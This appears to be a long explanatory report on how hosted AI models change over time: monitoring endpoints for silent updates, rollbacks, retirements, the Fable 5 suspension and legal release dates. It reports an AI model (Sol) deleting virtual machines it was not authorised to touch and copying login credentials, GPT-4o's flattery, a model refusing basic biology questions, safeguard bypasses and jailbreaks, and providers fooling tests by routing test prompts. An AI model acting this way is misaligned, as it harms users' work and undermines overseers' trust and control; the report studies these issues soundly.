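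Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One can be confirmed from Together AI's public change log. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to a different model with 14 billion parameters. It had announced the switch, so this was not a silent update. The other seven have no such confirmation, although another entry in the log may help explain two of them.

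### What these tests can miss or misread

A detected change may be harmless. The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. On another endpoint, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues saw the text of the tokens change while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far apart two endpoints' answers were and how much their scores on a coding test differed (R² = 0.39).

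The size of a detected shift is a poor guide to its importance, and the tests don't reveal its cause. New weights, a rewritten system prompt and a different chip can all shift the same probabilities. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine but that providers should disclose them so that customers can check whether their own uses are affected.

Tests that use a single token also miss changes that affect only certain conversations. If a provider tightened a safety classifier for questions about viruses, the answer to "x" would stay the same. A model could become more forgetful in long sessions, as Claude Code did in spring 2026, without its first word changing. Cutting the reasoning budget might shorten the model's reasoning but leave its opening unchanged.

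Faults that affect only a few requests are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a tester sending one request an hour would have had only a 17% chance of hitting it in a day. Even if the tester had hit it, one odd answer among 24 would have looked like noise.

Chat products are harder to test than APIs. A chat website returns only text, and the tester usually can't set the temperature or choose a snapshot. The answer may also depend on the app's other components and on saved information about the user. Because companies assign each account to a fixed group in an A/B test, a tester with one account sees only one version. If 1% of users have an update, 100 randomly assigned accounts would have only a 63% chance of including at least one that has it.

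A provider could try to hide a change by recognising test prompts and sending them to the original model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. An hourly request consisting only of "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reply that a provider that did this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that exposure would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for large companies but less so for anonymous resellers. Testers can make recognition harder by keeping their prompts private and sending them from ordinary accounts among normal requests. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that no test of this kind can catch a provider that knows the prompts and has tuned its system to pass.

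For the same reason, passing a test cannot complete a chain of custody. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is supplying the right model. Stronger proof would need the provider's help. The provider could, for example, run the model inside a sealed part of a chip that signs each answer along with a record of the exact configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this feasible but expensive because it requires suitable hardware and a system for managing the keys.

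A provider can also make testing harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there more expensive, though OpenAI's own API still allowed them. Terms of service may also be an obstacle, since some, such as Cohere's, restrict benchmarking. A company checking that its own product still works is in a stronger position than a researcher who wants to publish a ranking, but both should read the terms first, especially before automating a chat website.

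### A monitoring routine for a small team

A team that depends on one or two models can do useful monitoring with a few hours' work and a small budget. It should first remove the sources of variation it controls by requesting a dated snapshot if there is one, setting the temperature and reasoning effort explicitly, and choosing one host if it uses a service such as OpenRouter. It should also save every test answer with the time, the settings and the model name the API returned.

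The team can then set up a cheap alarm. If the API returns log-probabilities, the team can send one short prompt every hour and compare the latest 24 results with 24 from the start. If it doesn't, sending five border inputs once a day and collecting three answers to each is enough. At the prices Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues paid, even hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The team could run the same check on a second provider's model as a control. If both alarms go off in the same hour, the fault is probably in the team's own software.

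Two weeks of results should show how much the system normally varies, and the team can set its alarm threshold above that. Some endpoints are too unstable for a sensitive alarm. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra registered as a change, while checks of the same model at its developer, Moonshot, registered none. The team should also keep its first set of answers as the baseline until it confirms a change, so that it can detect gradual drift. Leshin and colleagues add up the evidence from successive comparisons with a fixed baseline, and their system detected a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but only after 18 checks.

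The alarm shows only that something has changed, so the team also needs a test based on its own work. About 100 private prompts, with five answers to each, is a reasonable size. The prompts should include some long conversations, tasks that use tools, and requests close to what the safety classifiers block. A script can record separately whether each answer had the right format, whether its content was correct, whether the model refused, and how long the answer was. Chen and colleagues' coding result shows why format and correctness need separate scores. If the model normally gets 90% right, 500 answers at each date give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five or six points. With 500 tokens in and 300 out per request, each run would cost about $2.55 at the GPT-4.1 prices used above. The team can run the test after every alarm, and also once a week because some of the changes that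 matter most won't trigger the alarm.

| Alarm | Result on the team's own tasks | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No worse | Note the date and carry on |
| Yes | Right answers in the wrong format | Fix the prompt or the software that reads the output |
| Yes | More errors or refusals | Repeat from a second account, then move important work to a version that passes |
| No | Worse | Check the team's own recent changes first, then look for faults in long answers, tools or safety filters |

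*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that customers treat model updates like updates to other software they depend on, and test them before adopting them. With a hosted model, customers can often test an update only after it has arrived. They should therefore run the same tasks on at least one alternative model in advance, so they know where to move their work if the main model fails.

If the results are worse, the team should also check the provider's change log and status page and send the provider a report. The report is more useful if it includes the prompts, the answers from before and after, and the hour in which they began to differ, rather than just a complaint that the model "seems worse", because an engineer can match those details against the provider's own record of what it changed.

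## Rolling back, switching off and retiring a model

When a provider learns that an update has made its model worse, it can edit the system prompt, restore the previous version, build a corrected version or stop serving the model. How quickly it can do each depends on what it prepared before the fault appeared.

### What a rollback requires

To roll back a model, the provider needs a working copy of the whole old system. The weights are easy to keep: storing DeepSeek V3.2's, which take up about 690 gigabytes, costs around $14 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. But the provider tested those weights with a particular system prompt, set of classifiers and version of the serving software. If it has since rewritten the classifiers or added a tool that the old model wasn't trained to use, restoring the weights alone creates a combination that nobody has tested.

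The old version also needs servers, and most are running the new one. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers at its busiest and has 1,100, of which 100 still run the old version. Engineers can switch 100 servers at a time, loading the old weights and checking that they work, while keeping 1,000 in service. If each batch takes an hour, they need nine hours to get 1,000 servers onto the old version. If the service has only 1,050 servers, with 50 on the old version, they need 19 hours. A company could keep a second full set running and switch within minutes, but it would pay for twice the computing it normally uses.

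The company should also decide in advance what would make it roll back a model. OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update in June 2025 because automated content flags had increased, but two months earlier it had no such measure for flattery. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a draft scale for jailbreaks that could be used to trigger a rollback. It scores a technique on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft had no numerical thresholds, so it did not specify when Anthropic would withdraw a model.

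Finally, someone needs the authority to act at any hour. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday. If the engineer on duty has to wait for a managers' meeting on Monday, it makes little difference whether the servers take nine hours or 19.

### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | How fast | How completely it removes the fault | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | From the next request after the edit | Partly, if the fault is in the weights | May change unrelated answers |
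| Full rollback | About 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025 | Completely, if the old version did not have the fault | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Corrected version | 18 days for Fable 5, including talks with the government | Depends on the repair | May bring new faults |
| Complete shutdown | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Stops all new answers | Everyone loses the model |

A provider can use several of these measures in turn. In April 2025, OpenAI first patched the prompt, which reduced the model's flattery while engineers prepared the rollback.

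A rollback works well when the company doesn't yet understand the fault, because it only has to know that the old version was better. It can be wrong about that, and the old version may share the fault. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had also flattered people, though less. Only a corrected version can keep an update's improvements and remove its fault, but it needs as much testing as any other update, despite the pressure to release it quickly. Anthropic's repair of its sampling code in August 2025, for example, exposed another bug.

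Shutdown makes sense when each further answer could do serious harm and no safe version is ready. xAI did this with Grok in July 2025. Shutdown is hard to justify for a fault that affects few people, since everyone else loses a service that was working for them.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an older model does not reverse decisions users have already made, such as stopping medication because a chatbot praised the decision. The company could write to the people who got the worst answers, but only while it still has the conversations and can search them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, so an investigator who starts in the sixth week may find that the relevant conversations have been deleted.

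Agents make this problem worse because they act without waiting for a person to read an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents in ChatGPT that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. If a faulty version of such an agent sends an email, the provider can replace the model a minute later, but the recipient still has the email. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, and a bank may reverse a payment. The new model may also take over a half-finished job and rely on the faulty one's notes. A provider can limit the damage by logging the model version with every action and asking for approval before any irreversible action.

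Stored memories can carry a fault into the restored version. Suppose a flattering model saves the note "User has discovered a new law of physics". After the rollback, the older model will read that note at the start of later conversations and may treat it as a fact. Old chats have a similar effect, because a model reads the earlier replies in a conversation before it continues. A provider that labels each memory with the version that wrote it can delete or recheck the memories from the faulty version. Without labels, the provider would have to select them by date, which works poorly when users got the update on different days.

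Customers may also have built products on the new version, with prompts adjusted to it and perhaps a database filled with its answers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies that used the suspended models to look for aliases, routing rules and fallbacks that might still lead to a withdrawn model. Before moving work to a substitute, a company may also have to check its promises to customers and repeat any validation that regulators in its industry require. The firm also advises companies to record when access stopped and which model took over.

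### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards because it was for general use. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

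The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an internet address shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship. It therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the suspension with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:57 p.m., and the next request failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have kept customers' software running by automatically redirecting requests to Opus 4.8, as DeepSeek did with V4 Flash. But an error prevents customers from mistaking one model's answers for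 another's, which matters to a company that has validated only one of the models.

The government gave its reasons slowly and in little detail. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, though he cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought that Amazon had raised concerns about a way round the safeguards and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

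In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required.

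Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that this did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later confirmed that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

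If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could repeat them. The government's worry was also reasonable. On 12 June officials could not be sure that the technique would work only on simple tasks, and waiting to find out might have been dangerous with a model this strong.

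The order was still a poor way to address that worry. It would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass while preventing a teacher in Canada from asking Fable 5 for a lesson plan. A temporary block on all cybersecurity requests would have addressed the danger more directly without affecting most customers.

Lawyers also doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Its rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the model's weights or code. The department might respond that a foreign company can train its own model on the replies and so copy some of the original's abilities. However, the same rules let American companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can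 sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had published three opinions treating remote use of software as not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

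Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. According to Bove, the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. This way the government at least knew who was using the model. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

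Fable 5 returned under the same name, but the served system had changed. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that, by its own measurements, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It also said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for an immediate shutdown looks weaker, but the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

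Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, with more limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The coding complaint fits the change Anthropic described, but the biology complaint is harder to assess because Fable 5 had blocked some biology requests from the start. To measure the difference, customers needed answers saved during the three days before the shutdown, and few had collected a baseline that quickly.

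The training data of a later model, Opus 5, ended before the suspension, so Anthropic described the events in the model's system prompt and instructed it not to deny that they had happened (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI had caused a similar disruption by choice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Existing chats with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and chats with the reasoning model o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no deprecation period. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, OpenAI had retired models before, but never all of ChatGPT's models at once.

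Some users had lost a tool that suited their work, and others something closer to a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Altman soon promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers and called its abrupt removal "a mistake", according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. By 12 August, all paying users could select it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that a setting, switched on by default, also brought back GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

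OpenAI could reverse its decision within five days partly because it had never stopped offering the old models through its API. They were already running on its servers, so it mainly had to find the capacity and change the model menu.

Bringing back GPT-4o also had a downside. In April, Altman had called recent versions of it too sycophantic, and some of the people who missed it most may have missed the flattery. But suddenly removing a source of comfort can also hurt someone who depends on it. If OpenAI had kept both models available for a few months, people could have compared them, finished what they were doing and switched at their own pace.

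Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, at most about six weeks later. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI выводит из эксплуатации нескольких устаревших ИИ-моделей GPT* (2026). If that figure counts free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, the share among users who could choose it must have been higher.

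### The end of automatic routing for free users

In December 2025 OpenAI rolled back GPT-5's router for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI announced in a release note of 11 December, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, that ChatGPT would no longer switch these users' questions to the Thinking model automatically. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose Thinking themselves. OpenAI published the change with a date and a model name, so it was not a silent update, although The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* called the removal quiet.

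Paying subscribers kept automatic switching. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, where they could turn it on or off.

OpenAI said it rolled back the model router for free ChatGPT users to "maximise choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives other reasons. In the router's four months, the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they disliked waiting. OpenAI's note does not include these figures. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. Waiting times and cost are both plausible reasons, since reasoning models are slower and cost more to run, but it is difficult to tell from outside how much each mattered.

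"More choice" overstates what free users gained, because they could already choose a reasoning model before the router existed, and fewer than 1% did. Most of the users the router had been sending to a reasoning model probably stopped getting one, and never knew why their answers to hard questions had become quicker and less careful. OpenAI restored the pre-August way of choosing a model but gave free users a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, which it considered better than its predecessors, so some of them may have noticed no decline.

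### Retirement and the way back

OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company retires models once they are two generations back, to free computing capacity. A generation here must mean any new release, including point releases such as GPT-6.2, because ordinary chat moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in October and to GPT-6.2 in November.

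| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 13 February 2026 | Six weeks at most |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, for paying users | About three months after 5 May 2026 | Three months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 December 2026 | About a month |

The GPT-5.3 row comes from Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Notice periods have not steadily lengthened since Altman's promise, and under a rule that counts releases, people get less time whenever OpenAI releases models faster. GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available in ordinary chat for 139 days.

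After a company retires a model, it has fewer versions to return to. Once GPT-5.6 is retired, OpenAI can still move chat users from GPT-6.2 Sol back to GPT-6 Sol, which is enough if GPT-6.2 introduced the fault. But if the fault began with GPT-6 and nobody noticed until January, OpenAI will have just switched off GPT-5.6, the last version without it.

Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) counts hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these users think GPT-6 condenses text too much and loses nuance, so going back from GPT-6.2 to GPT-6 would not help them. Others find GPT-5.6 more reliable for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6.2's stricter limits get in the way of some legitimate security work, so this complaint is more than a matter of taste. However, the posts do not show how many people feel this way, and satisfied users rarely write to defend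 a new model.

Retiring an old model frees less computing capacity than the model was using, because its users move to another model. Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of chips, each loaded with one copy of one model. An old model with 0.1% of the traffic needs ten groups, but the company might keep 30 so that it has spares in several regions and can cope with busy hours. When the company retires the model, its users' requests go to another one, which needs about ten groups to answer them. The company therefore gains only the 20 spare groups, or 0.2% of the total, unless the new model needs less computing per request.

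With a release every month or two, however, the old models would accumulate, and the spare groups for ten of them would take up 2% of the chips. People would also have to maintain each model's safety filters and make it work with every new feature of the app, so a company has good reason not to keep them all. OpenAI cited limited usage when it retired o3 and GPT-4.5 in May 2026. A rule based on usage seems fairer than one based on the number of releases, since it would not remove a model that many people still prefer.

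The capacity saved by the two-generation rule is a weak reason to give paying customers only a month when the product has hundreds of millions of users. Giving them six months from the successor's release would cost little more and would let businesses test the new model on their own work before they had to switch. People who chat with a model for companionship need the time for different reasons, and OpenAI could help them by letting them try the successor in a copy of an existing conversation. At present it moves the conversation itself to a newer model, as it did when it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026.

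Retiring a model from ChatGPT doesn't necessarily make a rollback impossible. GPT-4o stayed in the API after it left the app in February 2026, and a company can keep any model's weights for a few dollars a month. Over time, however, the company loses the ability to put the model back into service quickly and safely. It could preserve that ability by regularly loading a recently retired model with its old prompt and filters, running the current safety tests on it, and timing the whole process.

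## Which date counts as the release

Laws and company policies often require a developer to take steps such as publishing a safety report before releasing a model, so the release date matters. Box, a cloud storage company that offers GPT-5.6 Sol to its customers, gives the model's release date as 9 July 2026, the day it became generally available. But OpenAI's staff and about 20 outside organisations were using Sol before that date, and four weeks after it, ChatGPT subscribers got a different version under the same name.

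### GPT-5.6 Sol from first use to retirement

| Date in 2026 | What changed | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, exact date unknown | Use of a version that was not yet final | OpenAI employees |
| 3 June | Start of outside attacks on the safeguards | Four private red-teaming organisations |
| 26 June | Limited preview in the API and Codex | About 20 approved organisations |
| 9 July | General availability in ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Any eligible customer |
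| 6 August | A new version in ordinary chat | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 23 December (planned) | Removal from ChatGPT, including Work and Codex | ChatGPT subscribers |

Sol could already do damage while only employees were using it. The July system card summarises misbehaviour in OpenAI's internal traffic. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). When Sol could not find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In a second case, it copied stored login credentials from one machine to another to restart a failed job.

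OpenAI changed the served system between 3 June and 9 July to fix weaknesses that testers found. At first, OpenAI's best automated attack got Sol to complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, Sol completed none. An early test result could therefore describe a system that no customer ever used.

The safety report also has several dates. OpenAI released the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the preview and promised an updated version at general availability. It corrected some of the charts the next day, published the updated version on 9 July and added more test results on 3 August.

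The launch on 9 July was also gradual, with OpenAI beginning to supply the models in stages that day, according to Asia Today's *오픈AI GPT-5.6 출시…클로드 페이블5 보다 속도·비용 우위 강조*. OpenAI had also planned to offer selected customers a much faster Sol on Cerebras chips in July, so some customers may have had another version of the served system with its own start date.

OpenAI's system card describes August's models as "distinct from" July's, but the August update changed neither the number nor "Sol" in the name. In the naming scheme that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, the number stands for a generation and "Sol" for a level of capability that can advance on its own schedule.

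Blake reports that Sol will leave ordinary chat, Work and Codex on 23 December but does not mention the API, so developers may be able to use it for longer.

### When EU duties begin

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties most duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market". This happens when a provider first supplies a model on the EU market for distribution or use in the course of business, whether paid or free. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, supply through an API or a chatbot counts.

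It is unclear whether the 26 June preview met this definition. It could have only if OpenAI supplied the model on the EU market. OpenAI gave the partners' names to the US government but publicly described them only as trusted partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were in the EU.

The purpose of the preview may also matter. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not yet placed them on the market. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards disrupted legitimate work, which is a kind of test. But its partners also used the models for their own work. The Act has no specific rule for a supply that serves both purposes.

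The Act is also unclear about internal use. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI reported that Sol had significantly accelerated its development work. A tool can speed up work without being essential to it, and the Act does not explain when a tool counts as essential.

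One EU duty can start before anyone uses the model. A provider that knows training will take more than 10²⁵ calculations must notify the Commission within two weeks, because the Act presumes that such a model could pose a systemic risk. OpenAI has not published the figure for Sol, but a flagship model seems likely to exceed the threshold. If Sol does, its first legal deadline probably fell before every date in the table except perhaps the start of internal use.

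For the largest models, the EU's Code of Practice provides much of the detail. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories complete a full assessment of systemic risk before placing a model on the market and give the EU's AI Office a report on it, normally by the date of placement. The Code's documentation form has separate fields for the date a model was first released through any channel and the date it was released on the EU market. The drafters evidently expected these dates to differ. For Sol, they could be 26 June and 9 July.

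### When an update becomes a new model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and nothing the same provider does to it afterwards makes it a new model. If July's Sol and August's Sol came from one pre-training run, as their shared name suggests, EU law treats them as one model that reached the market once, although OpenAI's system card treats them as two.

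Under the EU approach, a provider does not have to start again with every small update. However, an update can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without counting as a new placing on the market. The provider's main duty is then to keep its documentation up to date.

The Code goes further by requiring a signatory to repeat the risk assessment and update its report if a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Such changes can include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish this work before the change reaches the market. But the Code gives no number for "materially", and Abraham and Bucknall make the same complaint about similar terms in other rules.

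Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model using more than a third of the original training compute normally becomes the provider of the modified model. Abraham and Bucknall link this threshold to Article 25 of the Act, but that article concerns high-risk AI systems. The threshold does not apply when OpenAI updates Sol, its own model, however large the update.

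The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. Counting from 9 July, Sol's would be due in January 2027, by which time OpenAI will have removed Sol from ChatGPT. Six months is also long compared with the 56 days between the releases of Sol and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deployment more precisely, as a developer making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the discussion below assumes that Sol is one of them.

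OpenAI's testers on 3 June clearly fell under the exception for evaluation. The preview partners probably did not, since they were customers with their own work to do, but the law has no test for identifying the main purpose when there are two. The question had little practical effect here because a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys the model, and OpenAI published a system card on the day the preview began.

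The report must also include the model's release date. The law doesn't define this term, so a developer in OpenAI's position could probably defend either 26 June or 9 July.

SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. It also has to send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This approach suits a stage with no public launch date. But the law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so Sol's deletion of three virtual machines is far below the threshold.

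A developer also has to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version. The law requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model qualifies, so each company sets its own threshold. A company has some reason to set it high, because every update above it means more work and public scrutiny. OpenAI avoided the issue on 6 August by publishing a system card for the new Sol the same day.

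New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, nine days after OpenAI plans to remove Sol from ChatGPT, so the law covers none of the dates in Sol's history so far. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's. If OpenAI still offers Sol through the API in 2027 and changes it substantially, the New York law could apply to that update.

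| Event | EU rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Exempt if purely internal and not essential to a product; "essential" undefined | No transparency report, but the framework and summaries must cover catastrophic risks |
| 3 June, outside testers | Probably not a placing on the market | Not deployment |
| 26 June, preview | No clear answer | Probably deployment |
| 9 July, general availability | Placing on the market, if it had not already happened | Deployment, if it had not already happened |
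| 6 August, new version | Probably the same model; new assessment first if the change is material | New report if OpenAI's own criteria count it as substantially modified |
| 23 December, removal | No notice period | No notice period |

The US government used none of these definitions when it asked OpenAI to limit the preview. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, which cites Axios, the Commerce Department approved the July launch after CAISI ran additional tests. General availability was therefore the date that mattered most to federal officials, although no binding standards for releasing such models existed at that point.

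### What makes a company test again

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers new agents for internal use if they substantially advance what AI can do. An existing model needs another review if a major change in deployment means the earlier reports no longer apply, or if an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The last condition is partly circular, because OpenAI must run at least some tests to discover an unexpected gain.

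The date by which OpenAI must have safeguards ready depends on the model's risk level. A model rated High needs them before external deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. July's Sol was rated High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so its safeguards were due before its external launch. GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI also needed safeguards while developing it.

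OpenAI assessed August's Sol again and gave it the same ratings. It has also retested models whose weights did not change. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more parallel computing. OpenAI (2026) generally applied GPT-5.5's safety results to Pro and tested Pro separately where the extra computing could affect the risk. It updated the system card on 24 April to describe the safeguards for the API.

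Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now relies on risk reports every three to six months, with an additional analysis when the company deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. The old numerical trigger was easier to check, but it could miss a small change with a large effect because it measured effort. The new policy can take such a change into account, but it leaves more to Anthropic's judgement.

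Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company also applies some reviews to large-scale internal use.

None of these triggers would clearly have applied to the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI published its framework nine days before it began rolling out the update, but the framework covers severe harm from areas such as biology and hacking, and the update did not make the model more capable in either. A company can therefore follow such a policy fully and still release a chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking their medication.

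### Is there still one moment of release?

The best argument for a single release date is that people can enforce it. A regulator can check whether a report existed on the day a model became generally available, and a customer knows when the developer's public promises start to apply. Sol's launch on 9 July was also a real decision. Until then, OpenAI could identify every organisation with access and cut any of them off, but afterwards it had to rely on safeguards to deal with users it didn't know.

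OpenAI knew those safeguards were imperfect. In every round of testing so far, the UK's AI Security Institute had found, often within hours, universal jailbreaks that worked across many hacking requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more. So on a particular day, someone had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, and it is reasonable to require published evidence for that decision.

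Treating general availability as a model's only release has a weakness, which is that it excludes later updates. GPT-4o had been generally available for almost a year when OpenAI updated it in April 2025, so the update, which had no system card, would not count as a release.

Others would say that access, functions and scale grow gradually, so the risk doesn't all arise on one date. OpenAI called Sol's launch a "phased release". Different people were also at risk at different times. Employees could lose their files while the model was still internal. Operators of poorly protected computers had more reason to worry from 9 July, when many more people could use Sol. The August update reached people who use ordinary chat to talk about their health or their feelings.

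But the risk probably rose in a few large steps rather than smoothly, and OpenAI chose the day for each one. A rule can therefore require something different at each step, such as monitoring before internal use and a full report before general availability. This seems better than looking for one date that suits every duty.

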